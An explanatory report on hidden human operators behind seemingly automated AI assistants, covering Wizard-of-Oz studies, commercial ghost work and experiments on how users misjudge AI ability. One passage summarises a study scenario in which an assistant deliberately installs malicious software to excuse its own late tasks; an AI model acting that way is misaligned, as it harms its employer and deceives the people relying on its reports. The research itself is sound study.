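# How hidden human operators distort what users learn to expect from AI assistants

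## Hidden operators, Wizard-of-Oz studies and what users can misjudge

Some AI assistants that look automated rely on people their users don't know about. Suppose a user asks the assistant on her phone to ring a hair salon and book an appointment for Thursday. A few minutes later, the app displays the time of the booking and a summary of the call. She assumes software made the call, but the app passed her request to a contractor in a call centre, who rang the salon and talked to the receptionist. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which contractors made calls in much this way.

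The contractor is a hidden operator, a person who produces or completes an assistant's responses or actions live while the user believes software is doing it. Researchers use hidden operators in experiments to try out a system before anyone has built it. Such an experiment is called a Wizard-of-Oz study, and the hidden person is the wizard. Companies use hidden operators in products, where the operators' labour is a form of ghost work, which is paid human work that keeps a seemingly automated service running without its users seeing it. In both settings, the user bases her idea of "the AI" on behaviour that is partly a person's.

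### Live, and unknown to the user

Nearly every current AI system depends on human work. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) noted that people select, clean and label the data that models learn from, and that OpenAI has people score answers to improve its models. These workers are not hidden operators, because they finish their work before the conversation starts. Software composes the reply, so the reply is fair evidence of what the software can do.

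Other people read conversations afterwards, to check quality or look for abuse. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, points to the people who read ChatGPT users' chats. These reviewers don't affect the answer a user got, so a user who has never heard of them is mistaken about her privacy but may still understand the software correctly.

In an announced handover, a customer-service chat, for example, displays a notice that a human agent is joining. A person then answers live, but the user knows it from then on and can choose her words accordingly. The notice is a form of operator disclosure, which means telling users that a person is or may be behind an assistant. Most disclosure laws instead address AI disclosure, which means telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

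Axios found technology companies using the phrase "human in the loop" for people who give a chatbot its instructions, people who take over at key moments and people who check the finished work. In this report, the phrase means any arrangement in which a person checks, corrects or completes an automated system's work, whether or not users know about it. Because this covers both advertised and concealed human checkers, a company can truthfully promise a human in the loop without telling users when, or whether, a person is talking to them.

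### How much the person does

A wizard may stand in for all or part of the system (*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, 2025). *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) treats these possibilities as a continuum. It borrows a scheme from Dow and colleagues in which the wizard starts as a controller who simulates the technology, becomes a moderator who approves its output, and ends as a supervisor who overrides it only when necessary.

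Full simulation is at the controller's end of the range. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 14 people explored a data dashboard with what the researchers told them was an AI assistant. A researcher watched their shared screens, listened to them think aloud, decided when to interrupt and wrote every message in the chat. Full simulation can also leave the operator very little to decide. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants believed that an autonomous system was reasoning alongside them about moral dilemmas. A confederate was actually playing them prerecorded messages, in a synthetic robotic voice and in a fixed order.

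Human fallback is a routing rule under which a person takes over only when the software fails or is likely to fail. Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984), at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, built an early, clear example. They asked 67 novices to handle electronic mail by typing whatever commands seemed natural. If the software could parse a command, it responded by itself. If it could not, it alerted a hidden operator, who saw a copy of the participant's screen and quickly judged whether the command was simple enough for a program to parse. If it was, the operator typed a version that the software accepted, and the session continued as though the participant had typed it. Otherwise, the operator let an error message through. The first version of the software could recognise 7 percent of all the participants' commands, and the last version 76 percent.

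Fallback is the most misleading arrangement for the user. Full simulation gives her no evidence about the software, while fallback gives her some real evidence from the easy cases and mixes it with failures that an operator has repaired, which look exactly the same to her. She can't tell which cases the software failed on, and those are the ones she most needs to see.

In human approval of machine drafts, software proposes output and a person accepts it, edits it or chooses among options. Schlögl and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that offers the wizard several candidate transcriptions to choose from, and set-ups in which the wizard corrects the output of an error-prone component before the user sees it. The person does even less in remote supervision, watching a system that runs by itself and stepping in occasionally. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (2018), John F. Kelley, who gave the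 Wizard-of-Oz method its name, recalls a supposedly driverless pizza truck with a human driver hidden in a box over the passenger seat. That was full simulation, but it would have been remote supervision if the truck had driven itself and someone at a distant desk had taken control when it got stuck.

### The listening typewriter and the man behind the curtain

Schlögl and colleagues trace the practice to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk with a human standing in for the machine. During the 1970s, students in the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran what they called "experimenter in the loop" studies. Kelley, one of those students, coined the term "Wizard of Oz" around 1980. He took it from the novel, in which the wizard turns out to be a man working a machine from behind a screen, and he recalls that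 his own laboratory had a curtain.

In the best-known early study, *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (1983), John Gould and two colleagues at IBM tested how people would get on with a machine that displayed their dictation as text. Speech recognition was not yet good enough to build one, so a typist typed what the participants dictated, and the text appeared on their screens. Pettersson and Wik explain in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (2014) that the purpose was to gauge how much imperfection users would tolerate, and that the typist was too good for this. The system therefore replaced every word outside a preset dictionary with a row of Xs. This showed participants the limits of a plausible machine, whereas a company that uses a hidden operator to keep customers happy has every reason to conceal those limits.

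*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes how Kelley built a calendar program that took instructions in ordinary English. He interviewed 23 professionals about how they kept their appointments, and wrote the functions that would store and retrieve them. Next he ran sessions in which he simulated all of the language processing himself, and he used the sentences people typed to build a first real language processor. Fifteen further participants then used the program while he intervened wherever it went wrong, and after each session he added what it had lacked. The first of the fifteen contributed 55 words to the dictionary and the second 22 new ones, and after about ten one-hour sessions there was little left to add. Finally, six new participants used the program with no human help, and it handled between 86 and 97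 percent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

In that last stage, Kelley ran sessions without a wizard and published a figure for the software alone. Someone who has only used a service with human operators behind it has no such figure for judging the software.

Designers still have good reasons for the method. Of the 20 researchers and voice-interface designers whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed, 13 said they used it to explore design ideas before implementing them, and 8 to collect data. It lets them avoid building something that may turn out to be a bad idea. People also behave more naturally than they do with a mock-up. Pettersson and Wik note that test users hold back with paper prototypes because they can see how much the "system" depends on the person shuffling the sheets. They adopt a distinction between implemented automaticity, which is how much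 the machine does by itself, and perceived automaticity, which is how much it seems to do. A Wizard-of-Oz study keeps perceived automaticity high while implemented automaticity is low or zero.

What researchers simulate has changed as technology has advanced. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) observe in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* that the automated telephone services researchers once had to fake are now common. Their own study faked a voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner. Smashing Magazine's *Unmasking The Magic* (2025) applies the Wizard-of-Oz method to agentic AI, software that carries out tasks for its user. After a study, researchers ordinarily owe participants a debriefing that explains what they concealed and why.

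### Why companies do the same

A company can launch a product before the software is ready if people do the work the software can't yet do. Koebler calls it a tradition for firms to present a product as AI and for the public to find out later that people were doing some or all of the work. The operators also produce data, since each request they handle records what customers ask for and what a competent answer looks like. Kelley mentions phone systems that only appeared to recognise speech, which developers used to gather samples for training real ones. Operators can also step in where the software fails. In the Muse test, according to Paul, a Meta executive put the success rate of human callers at up to 95 to 98 percent, above that of the AI.

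Such stopgaps tend to last. In 2017, Manavi, Carros and colleagues built a web dashboard as a temporary way to control Pepper, a humanoid robot they take into care homes (*Wizard of Oz*, 2025). Pepper often failed to pick up the voices of small girls, and commercial speech recognition did not fix this, so the researchers interpreted what the children had said and typed replies for the robot to speak. Eight years later they still had the dashboard and described the wizard as a permanent element of their research. A business that would lose customers if it removed its operators has a stronger motive to keep them than this university project, which had no sales to protect.

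Porcheron and colleagues compare the hidden operators in Wizard-of-Oz studies with the hidden workers in crowdwork systems, which distribute small tasks to many people online. They judge the Wizard-of-Oz study more actively deceptive, because the experiment fails unless participants believe they are dealing with a machine. That seems right about intentions, but how long the false belief lasts also matters. A laboratory participant may hold it for an hour before someone corrects it, whereas a customer can hold it for as long as she uses the product and act on it every day.

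### What the user can get wrong

Hidden operators can lead a user to misjudge what the software can do. Trust calibration is the match between how far a user relies on a system and how reliable the system is for that task. After ten smooth salon bookings, the user in the opening example might let her assistant dispute a hospital bill by phone. If contractors made the difficult calls, she can infer little from those bookings about how the software would handle the dispute. A similar problem may have arisen in *PAPEL* (2026), a study in which parents taught English to preschool children through play, with help from an AI that a wizard simulated. One exhausted parent said, "I unconsciously imitate what the AI says." Relying on the finished product in this way would be appropriate only if its phrases were as good as the wizard's.

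If software and contractors together get 95 calls in 100 right, a user's reliance on the service can be well calibrated whatever she believes about how it works. That stops being true if the company withdraws the operators or she applies her expectations to another system. Carry-over is the effect of experience with one system on what a user expects of a later or different one. For example, she might install a rival assistant that has no call centre behind it and assume that it can also persuade a reluctant receptionist. Hidden operators can also make users underestimate AI. Nine of the 20 people whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed named the wizard's delays as a difficulty, and a user who waits while a contractor types may well conclude that AI is slow.

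Users can also be wrong about who receives what they say. Kelley had his participants enter their own real appointments, and they included a clinical psychologist, an attorney and the appointments secretary to a US senator. He told them that he would be next door watching the printout, but not that a second terminal showed him their every keystroke or that he might be the one replying. They knew he was observing but misjudged how closely. The tester in the Muse trial whom Koebler describes knew less, and shared information assuming that only an AI would handle it. How much an operator receives also varies a good deal. Manavi and colleagues want users to know whether the wizard sees live video, a transcript or only what is visible in the room.

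The remaining question is who, if anyone, is responding with feeling. This matters for attachment, a felt bond with an assistant, which studies measure by closeness, self-disclosure, feeling heard or distress at loss. For example, someone who confides in a companion app every evening and grieves when it shuts down is attached to it. Manavi and colleagues noticed a much milder effect. When they used the dashboard to prolong a conversation, people often kept talking to the robot and even came to like it. They had no comparison group, but they were troubled enough by this to raise the question of manipulation.

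The usual warning that nobody is there doesn't hold when an assistant has a hidden operator. A user who feels understood may be right that a person took in her words, but wrong about who that person is and on what terms they are listening. The wording of a reply is poor evidence of whether the operator feels anything for her. The Pepper dashboard, for example, has buttons for greetings, thanks and goodbyes, and room for about twenty prewritten sentences that the robot speaks at a click.

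## How people infer what an AI can do from what they see it do

A user works out what her assistant can do from what she has seen it do. When the salon booking comes through, she sees only the outcome and credits the software, because the app gives her no reason to think anyone else was involved. She may then expect the assistant to handle other phone calls or harder errands, such as the hospital bill, and she may expect the same of a rival assistant. This is a reasonable way to judge, since nobody can try out an assistant on every errand in advance. People judge a new plumber the same way, using a few jobs to predict how the rest will go.

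When a hidden operator does an AI assistant's work, users credit the machine with what a person did, and everything they then conclude about its abilities rests on that mistake. How wrong they are depends on how far people generalise, and from what. Researchers have measured this in some detail. None of the experiments below used a hidden operator, but they show what people conclude once they have credited a machine with an outcome, and that should be much the same whoever produced it.

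### From one task to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people form beliefs about an AI's other answers after seeing one of them. To measure this, they asked people how likely a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from academic subjects to reasoning puzzles.

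For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change what people expected of it on the other. An answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. When people did revise their expectations, the pattern was regular enough that a small language model could learn to predict which pairs would lead them to do so. The model predicted a 46 percent chance that a person would revise after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. Users therefore learn more from an AI's failures, which a hidden operator repairs, than from its successes.

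People can generalise wrongly about an AI even when no operator is involved. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it problems it can't solve, and will get more wrong answers from it than from the weaker model. The researchers found a hint of this in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when they were willing to rely on a model at 50 percent confidence, and worst when they required 99 percent. But the scores at the stricter threshold ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old, so the ranking matters less than how users come to overestimate a model.

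*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people generalise from an AI's performance much as they would from a pupil's, by inferring an overall level of ability. They take solving a hard problem as a sign of high ability and failing an easy one as a sign of low ability, judging difficulty by what people find hard or easy. The study used 414 school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82 percent and people scored 67 percent. ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, though about half as strongly as they expected this of another person. They also lowered their rating of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised it more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

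Dreyfuss and Raux then tested this on parents, using real errors from a parenting chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some reflected a misreading of the question that a person might make, and others did not. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, explaining where to install one is a more human mistake than recommending baby food. Of the parents who saw the less human errors, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more human ones.

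A hidden operator makes human mistakes. If the operator also catches the software's bizarre mistakes before they reach the user, the user sees only the kind of mistakes a person would make, and judging the assistant like a person seems to work. Without the operator, the software will fail more often, including in ways the user has no reason to check for.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after evidence that they don't. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 chances to send a problem either to a human or to an AI and see whether it succeeded. The AI solved 66 percent of the problems in both an easier and a harder set, while humans solved 78 percent of the easier set and 23 percent of the harder, so participants would have done best to use the AI only for the harder set. When the AI had a name and typed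 out its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a plain black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests that when a service's operators make its software seem more human, users can misjudge when to rely on it.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, which is at odds with Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they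 may have relied on that instead of on which diagrams the tool failed. The evidence that the number of failures influences users is therefore stronger than the evidence that their type does, and operators most directly reduce the number.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people as they used one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30, 60 and 90 percent respectively, and showed participants the correct answer after every trial. For every 10 points higher a participant estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula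 for learning from evidence, prescribes. The more accurate they believed the assistant to be, the more often they let it answer for them.

Biswas and colleagues count any spillover between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since skill at one task can be some evidence of skill at another when the same software does both. But with a hidden operator, even a sensible amount of spillover misleads the user, because some of the skill she has seen is the operator's.

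### From one system to another

Most of the evidence on how people generalize from one system to another concerns failures. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures in government services. In one, people read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care hours. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap was about the same among people who worked or had trained in technology.

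The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all alike. When they told participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common, the gap nearly disappeared. It also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision in the second state. A human checker thus seems to protect a system from the bad reputation of others, but only if people know the checker is there.

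One assistant's misconduct can similarly lower people's opinion of its whole group. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to excuse its own late tasks. When the groups were chatbots and human personal assistants, the misconduct lowered participants' opinion of either group to a similar extent. When the assistant had a name and participants were asked about AIs or humans in general, it lowered their opinion of AIs but not of humans.

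Both teams used short written scenarios, and Longoni and colleagues' gaps were mostly between half a point and one point on the scale. Neither team tested whether one AI's success changes expectations of others as much as its failure does. If people learn less from success than from failure across products, as Vafa and colleagues found within a single model, a competent hidden operator should raise expectations of other assistants less than a scandal would lower them.

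### A worked example

Suppose that software completes 60 percent of errands and people complete 97 percent. Both figures are assumed, although the second is in the range that Paul reports for human callers in the Muse test. Suppose also that the user starts with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After she has seen *s* successes in *n* errands, her best estimate of the success rate under Bayes' rule is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

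If the company sends a random half of the errands to people, the service succeeds 78.5 percent of the time, the average of 60 and 97. A typical record is 16 successes in 20, and the user's estimate is then 17/22, or 77 percent.

Under human fallback, an errand fails only if both the software and the person who takes over fail. This happens in 1.2 percent of cases (40 percent × 3 percent), so the service succeeds 98.8 percent of the time. The user has a 79 percent chance of seeing 20 successes in 20. If she does, her estimate is 21/22, or 95 percent.

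| Arrangement | Errands a person handles | Success the user sees | Typical record | Her estimate for the software | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0% | 60% | 12 of 20 | 59% | 60% |
| Half to people at random | 50% | 78.5% | 16 of 20 | 77% | 60% |
| Human fallback | 40% | 98.8% | 20 of 20 | 95% | 60% |

Fallback uses less human labour than random routing but raises the user's error from 17 points to 35, because it puts people to work where the software fails. This hides nearly every failure from the user, whereas random routing still lets half of the software's attempts reach the user unaltered, including failures.

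The loss is even greater if the user wants to know where the software's limits lie. Suppose the 60 percent is an average of simple bookings, where the software succeeds 95 percent of the time, and disputes, where it succeeds 25 percent of the time. Someone using the software alone would soon notice the 70-point gap. With random routing, she would see 96 percent for bookings and 61 percent for disputes, and the 35-point gap would still be a useful warning. With fallback, she would see 99.9 percent and 97.8 percent. That gap of about 2 points is too small for anyone to learn from 20 errands, or even 100, that she should not give this software the hospital bill.

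The example slightly overstates how well fallback works, because it assumes that the service notices every failure and that people do as well on the errands the software has failed as on any others. If people completed only 80 percent of the errands the software failed, the service would still succeed 92 percent of the time.

Real users also don't start from nothing or learn this fast. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, found that people expected about 75 percent accuracy from an email scheduling tool. What a company says about its AI matters too. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, found that people agreed more with a model that the researchers had described as advanced. If the user moved only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did, 20 successes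 would raise her estimate from 50 percent to roughly 73 percent, still 13 points too high.

Slow learning also hurts her later. She might move to a rival product with the same software but no operators, and treat her old record as evidence about it. Even if she follows Bayes' rule exactly, she'll put its success rate at 79 percent after another 20 errands and 8 failures. First impressions may make this worse. Chu and colleagues review experiments in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system for longer than later errors did, and the effect of later errors was only temporary. A company that uses operators mainly at launch therefore removes the errors that would have reduced reliance the most.

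### When the hidden person makes the software look worse

Operators can also lower expectations. If the people in the example were tired or badly briefed and completed only 40 percent of errands, random routing would bring the observed rate down to 50 percent, and the user would underrate the software by 10 points. She couldn't know that the worst failures were human. Fallback is safer in this respect, because an operator who steps in only after a real failure can't turn a success into a failure, although he can still make the user wait. If the company calls him in whenever failure seems likely, he may fail at errands the software would have completed.

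Even a careful operator lowers users' expectations on tasks where software does better than people. Sending half of the harder problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment to a hidden human would have cut the success rate from 66 percent to about 45. Software also did better on a test of everyday reasoning in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), where people averaged 71 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90. A user who unknowingly got half her answers from people like these participants and half from GPT-5.2 would see about 79 percent accuracy. She might keep checking answers she could safely have accepted.

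People judge an AI by the kinds of errors it makes as well as how often it makes them, because some errors annoy them more than others. Kocielnik and colleagues built two versions of their tool, which spotted meeting requests in emails, both 50 percent accurate. People thought the version that avoided false alarms was less accurate than the one that avoided missing requests, probably because a missed request took more work to put right. An operator who fixes only the most troublesome errors could improve a product's reputation by more than the rise in its success rate would justify, and one who adds such errors could harm it by more than the fall would justify.

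### After the user finds out

Suppose the user in the fallback example learns exactly how the service works. Her 20 successes are now almost worthless as evidence about the software, because the people behind it would have produced the same perfect record 54 percent of the time even if the software had failed every errand. If she returns to her uniform prior and applies Bayes' rule, accounting for the routing, her estimate is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent before she ran any errands.

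With so little evidence of her own, she may become suspicious. An insider at Meta whom Koebler quotes feared coverage like "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans". Siegler (2026), in *Meta Muse is People*, was not surprised by the arrangement but expected it to do nothing for public trust. AV Club's *Surprise, Meta's latest AI gimmick is just underpaid humans* described the use of human workers to make agents "look like magic" as typical of the whole AI industry.

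Readers who accept that will doubt assistants that really are automated and underestimate their software. Some of this doubt is reasonable, since each exposure of hidden operators is evidence that companies use them. The studies of transference suggest that people will doubt more than the evidence warrants, but those studies tested bad calculations and misconduct by the AI itself. After an exposure, people might instead blame the company and think no worse of other companies' software.

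### What experiments should find

Researchers could test this account by giving people the same software with and without hidden operators, then asking them to predict how well the software would do alone.

- **Routing.** With the same number of errands in human hands, users should overestimate the software more under fallback than under random routing. If only the amount of human work matters, the two groups should make the same error.
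- **Limits.** Users of a fallback service should be poor at saying which errands the software would fail. Their predictions for bookings and disputes should be close together, however far apart the true rates are.
- **Withdrawal.** When the operators leave, users should go on delegating too much for a while, and for longer if they had a longer run of successes beforehand.
- **Underestimation.** Where operators are slower or less accurate than the software, users should rate it lower and delegate less than people who have used it alone. A hidden person who always raised expectations, whatever the task, would count against the whole account.
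- **Exposure.** Users who learn about the operators should move back towards whatever they believed before they used the service, and not towards the software's true success rate. Their estimates for unrelated, fully automated assistants should drop as well, but by less if they hear that the systems work differently.

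## Experiments that replace or reveal the operator

Researchers have also run experiments with real hidden operators. In some, one group of participants has an operator and another has only software, but both groups believe the system runs by itself. If the groups behave differently, their beliefs about who is in control can't easily explain it, and the most likely cause is a difference in how well the systems performed. In other experiments, all participants have an operator, but researchers tell only some of them, to see what changes when people know.

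### A physics tutor with a hidden marker

Thomason and Litman (2013), in *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System*, compared two versions of a spoken tutor that taught basic Newtonian physics to university students. The tutor showed each question on screen and read it aloud in a synthetic voice, and the student answered out loud. For 21 students, a hidden person marked each answer right or wrong. For another 25, speech-recognition software transcribed the answer and a second program marked it. The tutor was otherwise the same, and nobody told the first group about the human marker.

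This wizard only marked the students' answers, which determined what the tutor asked next, and never communicated with the students directly. The software's marks agreed with a human's 87 percent of the time, and 72 percent of its mistakes were good answers that it marked wrong. It therefore rejected a good answer in about 9 of every 100 cases, and the student then had to complete a remedial dialogue.

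Those extra dialogues gave the two groups different mixes of questions, so Thomason and Litman compared the answers one question at a time. They measured 10 features of how students spoke, such as loudness and pitch, and 69 features of their vocabulary. Students with the human marker used a higher share of pronouns on all 10 questions where pronoun use differed significantly, and a higher share of function words on all 9 where that differed. Students with the software used a higher share of long words on all 9 questions where that differed. They also took longer to answer on 18 of the 19 questions where duration differed.

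These differences make sense if students with the human marker tended to answer in sentences and students with the software in single words. When the tutor asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students with the human marker said "they are opposite" and three said "opposite". With the software, two said the sentence and eight said the single word. The shorter answers took longer because more of the software's students spoke slowly and loudly, pronouncing every syllable, including one who took almost four seconds to say "yes".

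Thomason and Litman conclude that people speak differently when they lose confidence in a system's accuracy. That is plausible, since accuracy was almost the only difference between the groups, but they did not ask the students how accurate the tutor seemed. The groups also came from two separate experiments, and testing 79 features on each question should produce about four significant differences by chance. To account for chance differences, the researchers shuffled the students into random groups and discarded any question on which those groups also differed. The remaining questions covered 67 percent of all answers. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than that percentage, although a few unusually terse students could have affected many questions.

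### An android with an operator's voice

Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, made a similar comparison with ERICA, a human-looking robot at Kyoto University. ERICA either listened to people talk about subjects such as food and travel, or gave them a practice job interview. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but software ran only some sessions and a hidden operator ran the others. There were 209 listening sessions and 73 interviews, all in Japanese.

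The researchers divided each participant's speech at pauses of at least a fifth of a second. They counted fillers such as "um", backchannels (signs of listening such as "uh-huh"), and disfluencies such as broken-off words.

| Participants' speech | Listening: software | Listening: operator | Interview: software | Interview: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per stretch | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
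| Characters per second | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Stretches with a filler | 26.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| Stretches with a backchannel | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 17.1% |
| Stretches with a disfluency | 8.1% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for disfluencies in interviews. In both settings, people with an operator spoke faster, gave more backchannels and laughed more. But their stretches of speech were longer in the listening sessions and shorter in the interviews, and the difference in fillers also reversed between the two settings. The shorter stretches in interviews may partly reflect the extra backchannels, which are very short and lower the average. The physics students' fuller answers therefore don't generalize to all conversations with hidden operators.

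Elmers and colleagues suggest that interviewees used fewer fillers because the operator made the interview feel more real. The voice may also explain many of the differences, because ERICA's speaker played the operators' own voices, whereas the software used a synthetic one. People may have been responding to a warmer voice or better timing, and some may have guessed that they were talking to a person. That guess could have affected how they spoke. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues found that people used far more words to instruct a robot when they believed a person was operating it.

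The differences are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. Elmers and colleagues treated each stretch of speech as a separate observation, which gave them more than 40,000 for the listening sessions, but stretches from the same person resemble one another. The differences were also too small to identify an operator reliably. The best statistical model correctly classified whether the participant was talking to an operator for 71 percent of individual stretches in listening sessions and 69 percent in interviews. Always giving the same answer would have been right for 64 percent in listening sessions and 51 percent in interviews.

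People who all believed they were talking to a machine laughed more when a person was behind it. In interviews, they laughed in about five times as many stretches of conversation. This suggests that an operator's behaviour can make an exchange feel friendlier even if the user never suspects that anyone is there. But laughter is only a rough sign of attachment, and the synthetic voice may have been less fun to talk to.

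### What this means for data gathered with a wizard

The physics tutor's marking software was trained on answers that students gave when a human did the marking. It then had to mark students who spoke differently, apparently partly because of the software's own mistakes. Thomason and Litman cite earlier work by Drummond and Litman in which a small set of recordings from an automated tutor made better training data than a large set from a version with a wizard.

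Wizard data can still be good enough, as it was for Kelley's calendar program. But his participants typed, so his program did not have to handle people slowing down and over-pronouncing their words as they lost confidence in it.

A company that trains its software on requests its contractors have handled faces the same problem as the physics tutor. Its customers have learned to talk to an assistant that almost always understands them. When the software takes over, they will probably talk to it the same way at first, then adjust as it makes mistakes the contractors did not. Recordings made while contractors handled the requests contain little of that later behaviour.

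Thomason and Litman propose that wizards make deliberate mistakes, so that people respond as they would to a less accurate system. IBM's listening typewriter similarly displayed rows of Xs, which kept the wizard from seeming too good.

Elmers and colleagues also want to use their results to improve robots that run by themselves most of the time and hand over to an operator when necessary. They hope that a user's speech can signal when the operator should step in. In a commercial assistant, this would be human fallback triggered by the user's doubts. If she began to speak slowly and pronounce every syllable, a person could take over before the software failed again.

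### Telling adults who controls the robot

Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, asked whether a study needs to hide its human operator. They had 29 adults at a Swiss university play the board game Connect 4 against a computer, with a small robot suggesting moves. A hidden person always operated the robot. Before the game, the robot told 11 participants, "I am being controlled by a human", and told 9 others that it was fully autonomous. It didn't tell the remaining 9 whether anyone was controlling it.

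Each participant played three rounds. In the first, the robot suggested the best available moves against a weakened opponent, so the participant was sure to win. In the second, it suggested second-best moves against a perfect opponent, so the participant was sure to lose. In the third, it gave good advice again and the opponent weakened after a few turns, so anyone who followed the advice would probably win.

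Over the whole game, the three groups followed the robot's advice about equally. In the second round, participants whose robot had called itself autonomous followed it less than those whose robot had said nothing. In the third round, after the defeat, participants who knew about the operator followed it less than those whose robot had said nothing. Nasir and colleagues suggest that this group blamed the robot for the loss, while those with the supposedly autonomous robot blamed themselves for ignoring its advice.

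These results are weak evidence for that account. The researchers report a p-value of 0.05 for both differences, but the test statistics, 3.756 and 3.691, fall just short of the 3.84 that the usual threshold requires. They also made many comparisons between groups of about ten people. The operator took the suggested moves from a game-playing program, so even participants who heard that a person was in control were getting a machine's advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would be more or less likely to follow a person's own judgement.

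The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable or intelligent they found the robot, or in how much they said they trusted it. But when the robot asked them to prove that they were human, in a conversation after the game, participants gave fuller answers if it had called itself autonomous than if it had announced its operator. If that result holds up, people adjust what they say about themselves to whoever they think is listening, and a user with a hidden operator adjusts it for a machine when a person is listening.

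Many participants, however, did not believe what the robot told them. At the end, Nasir and colleagues asked each of them whether the robot had been autonomous or under human control:

| What the robot said | Thought it was autonomous | Unsure | Thought a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was autonomous | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A person controlled it | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only 7 of the 20 participants who heard a statement ended up believing it, and only 3 of the 11 who heard the truth did. Nasir and colleagues infer that people kept their earlier ideas about robots. They may be right, but nobody asked participants for their views beforehand, and participants may have changed their minds during the half-hour session. Either way, one spoken sentence was a poor way to disclose an operator. The widespread disbelief also makes the lack of differences in perception hard to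 interpret, since the announcement can't have had much effect on people who didn't believe it.

### Showing children the operator

Children seem to have taken in such information better in *The wizard and I* (2022), an experiment by van Straten and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. The 168 children, aged 7 to 10, each interacted once with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Some children knew about the operator and others did not, and in each group the robot described itself to only some of the children. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less human-like. But they did not see it as less alive or feel any less that someone was there with them, and they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. The robot's description of itself made children see it as less similar to them but did not affect closeness or trust.

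The drop in perceived autonomy suggests that the children understood what they had learned about the operator. Their unchanged closeness is therefore more informative than the unchanged ratings of Nasir and colleagues' adults. The sample of 168 children was also reasonably large. In an earlier experiment, *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) calculated that a comparison of two groups needs 128 children for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The later study could still have missed a small loss of closeness or trust, but probably not a large one.

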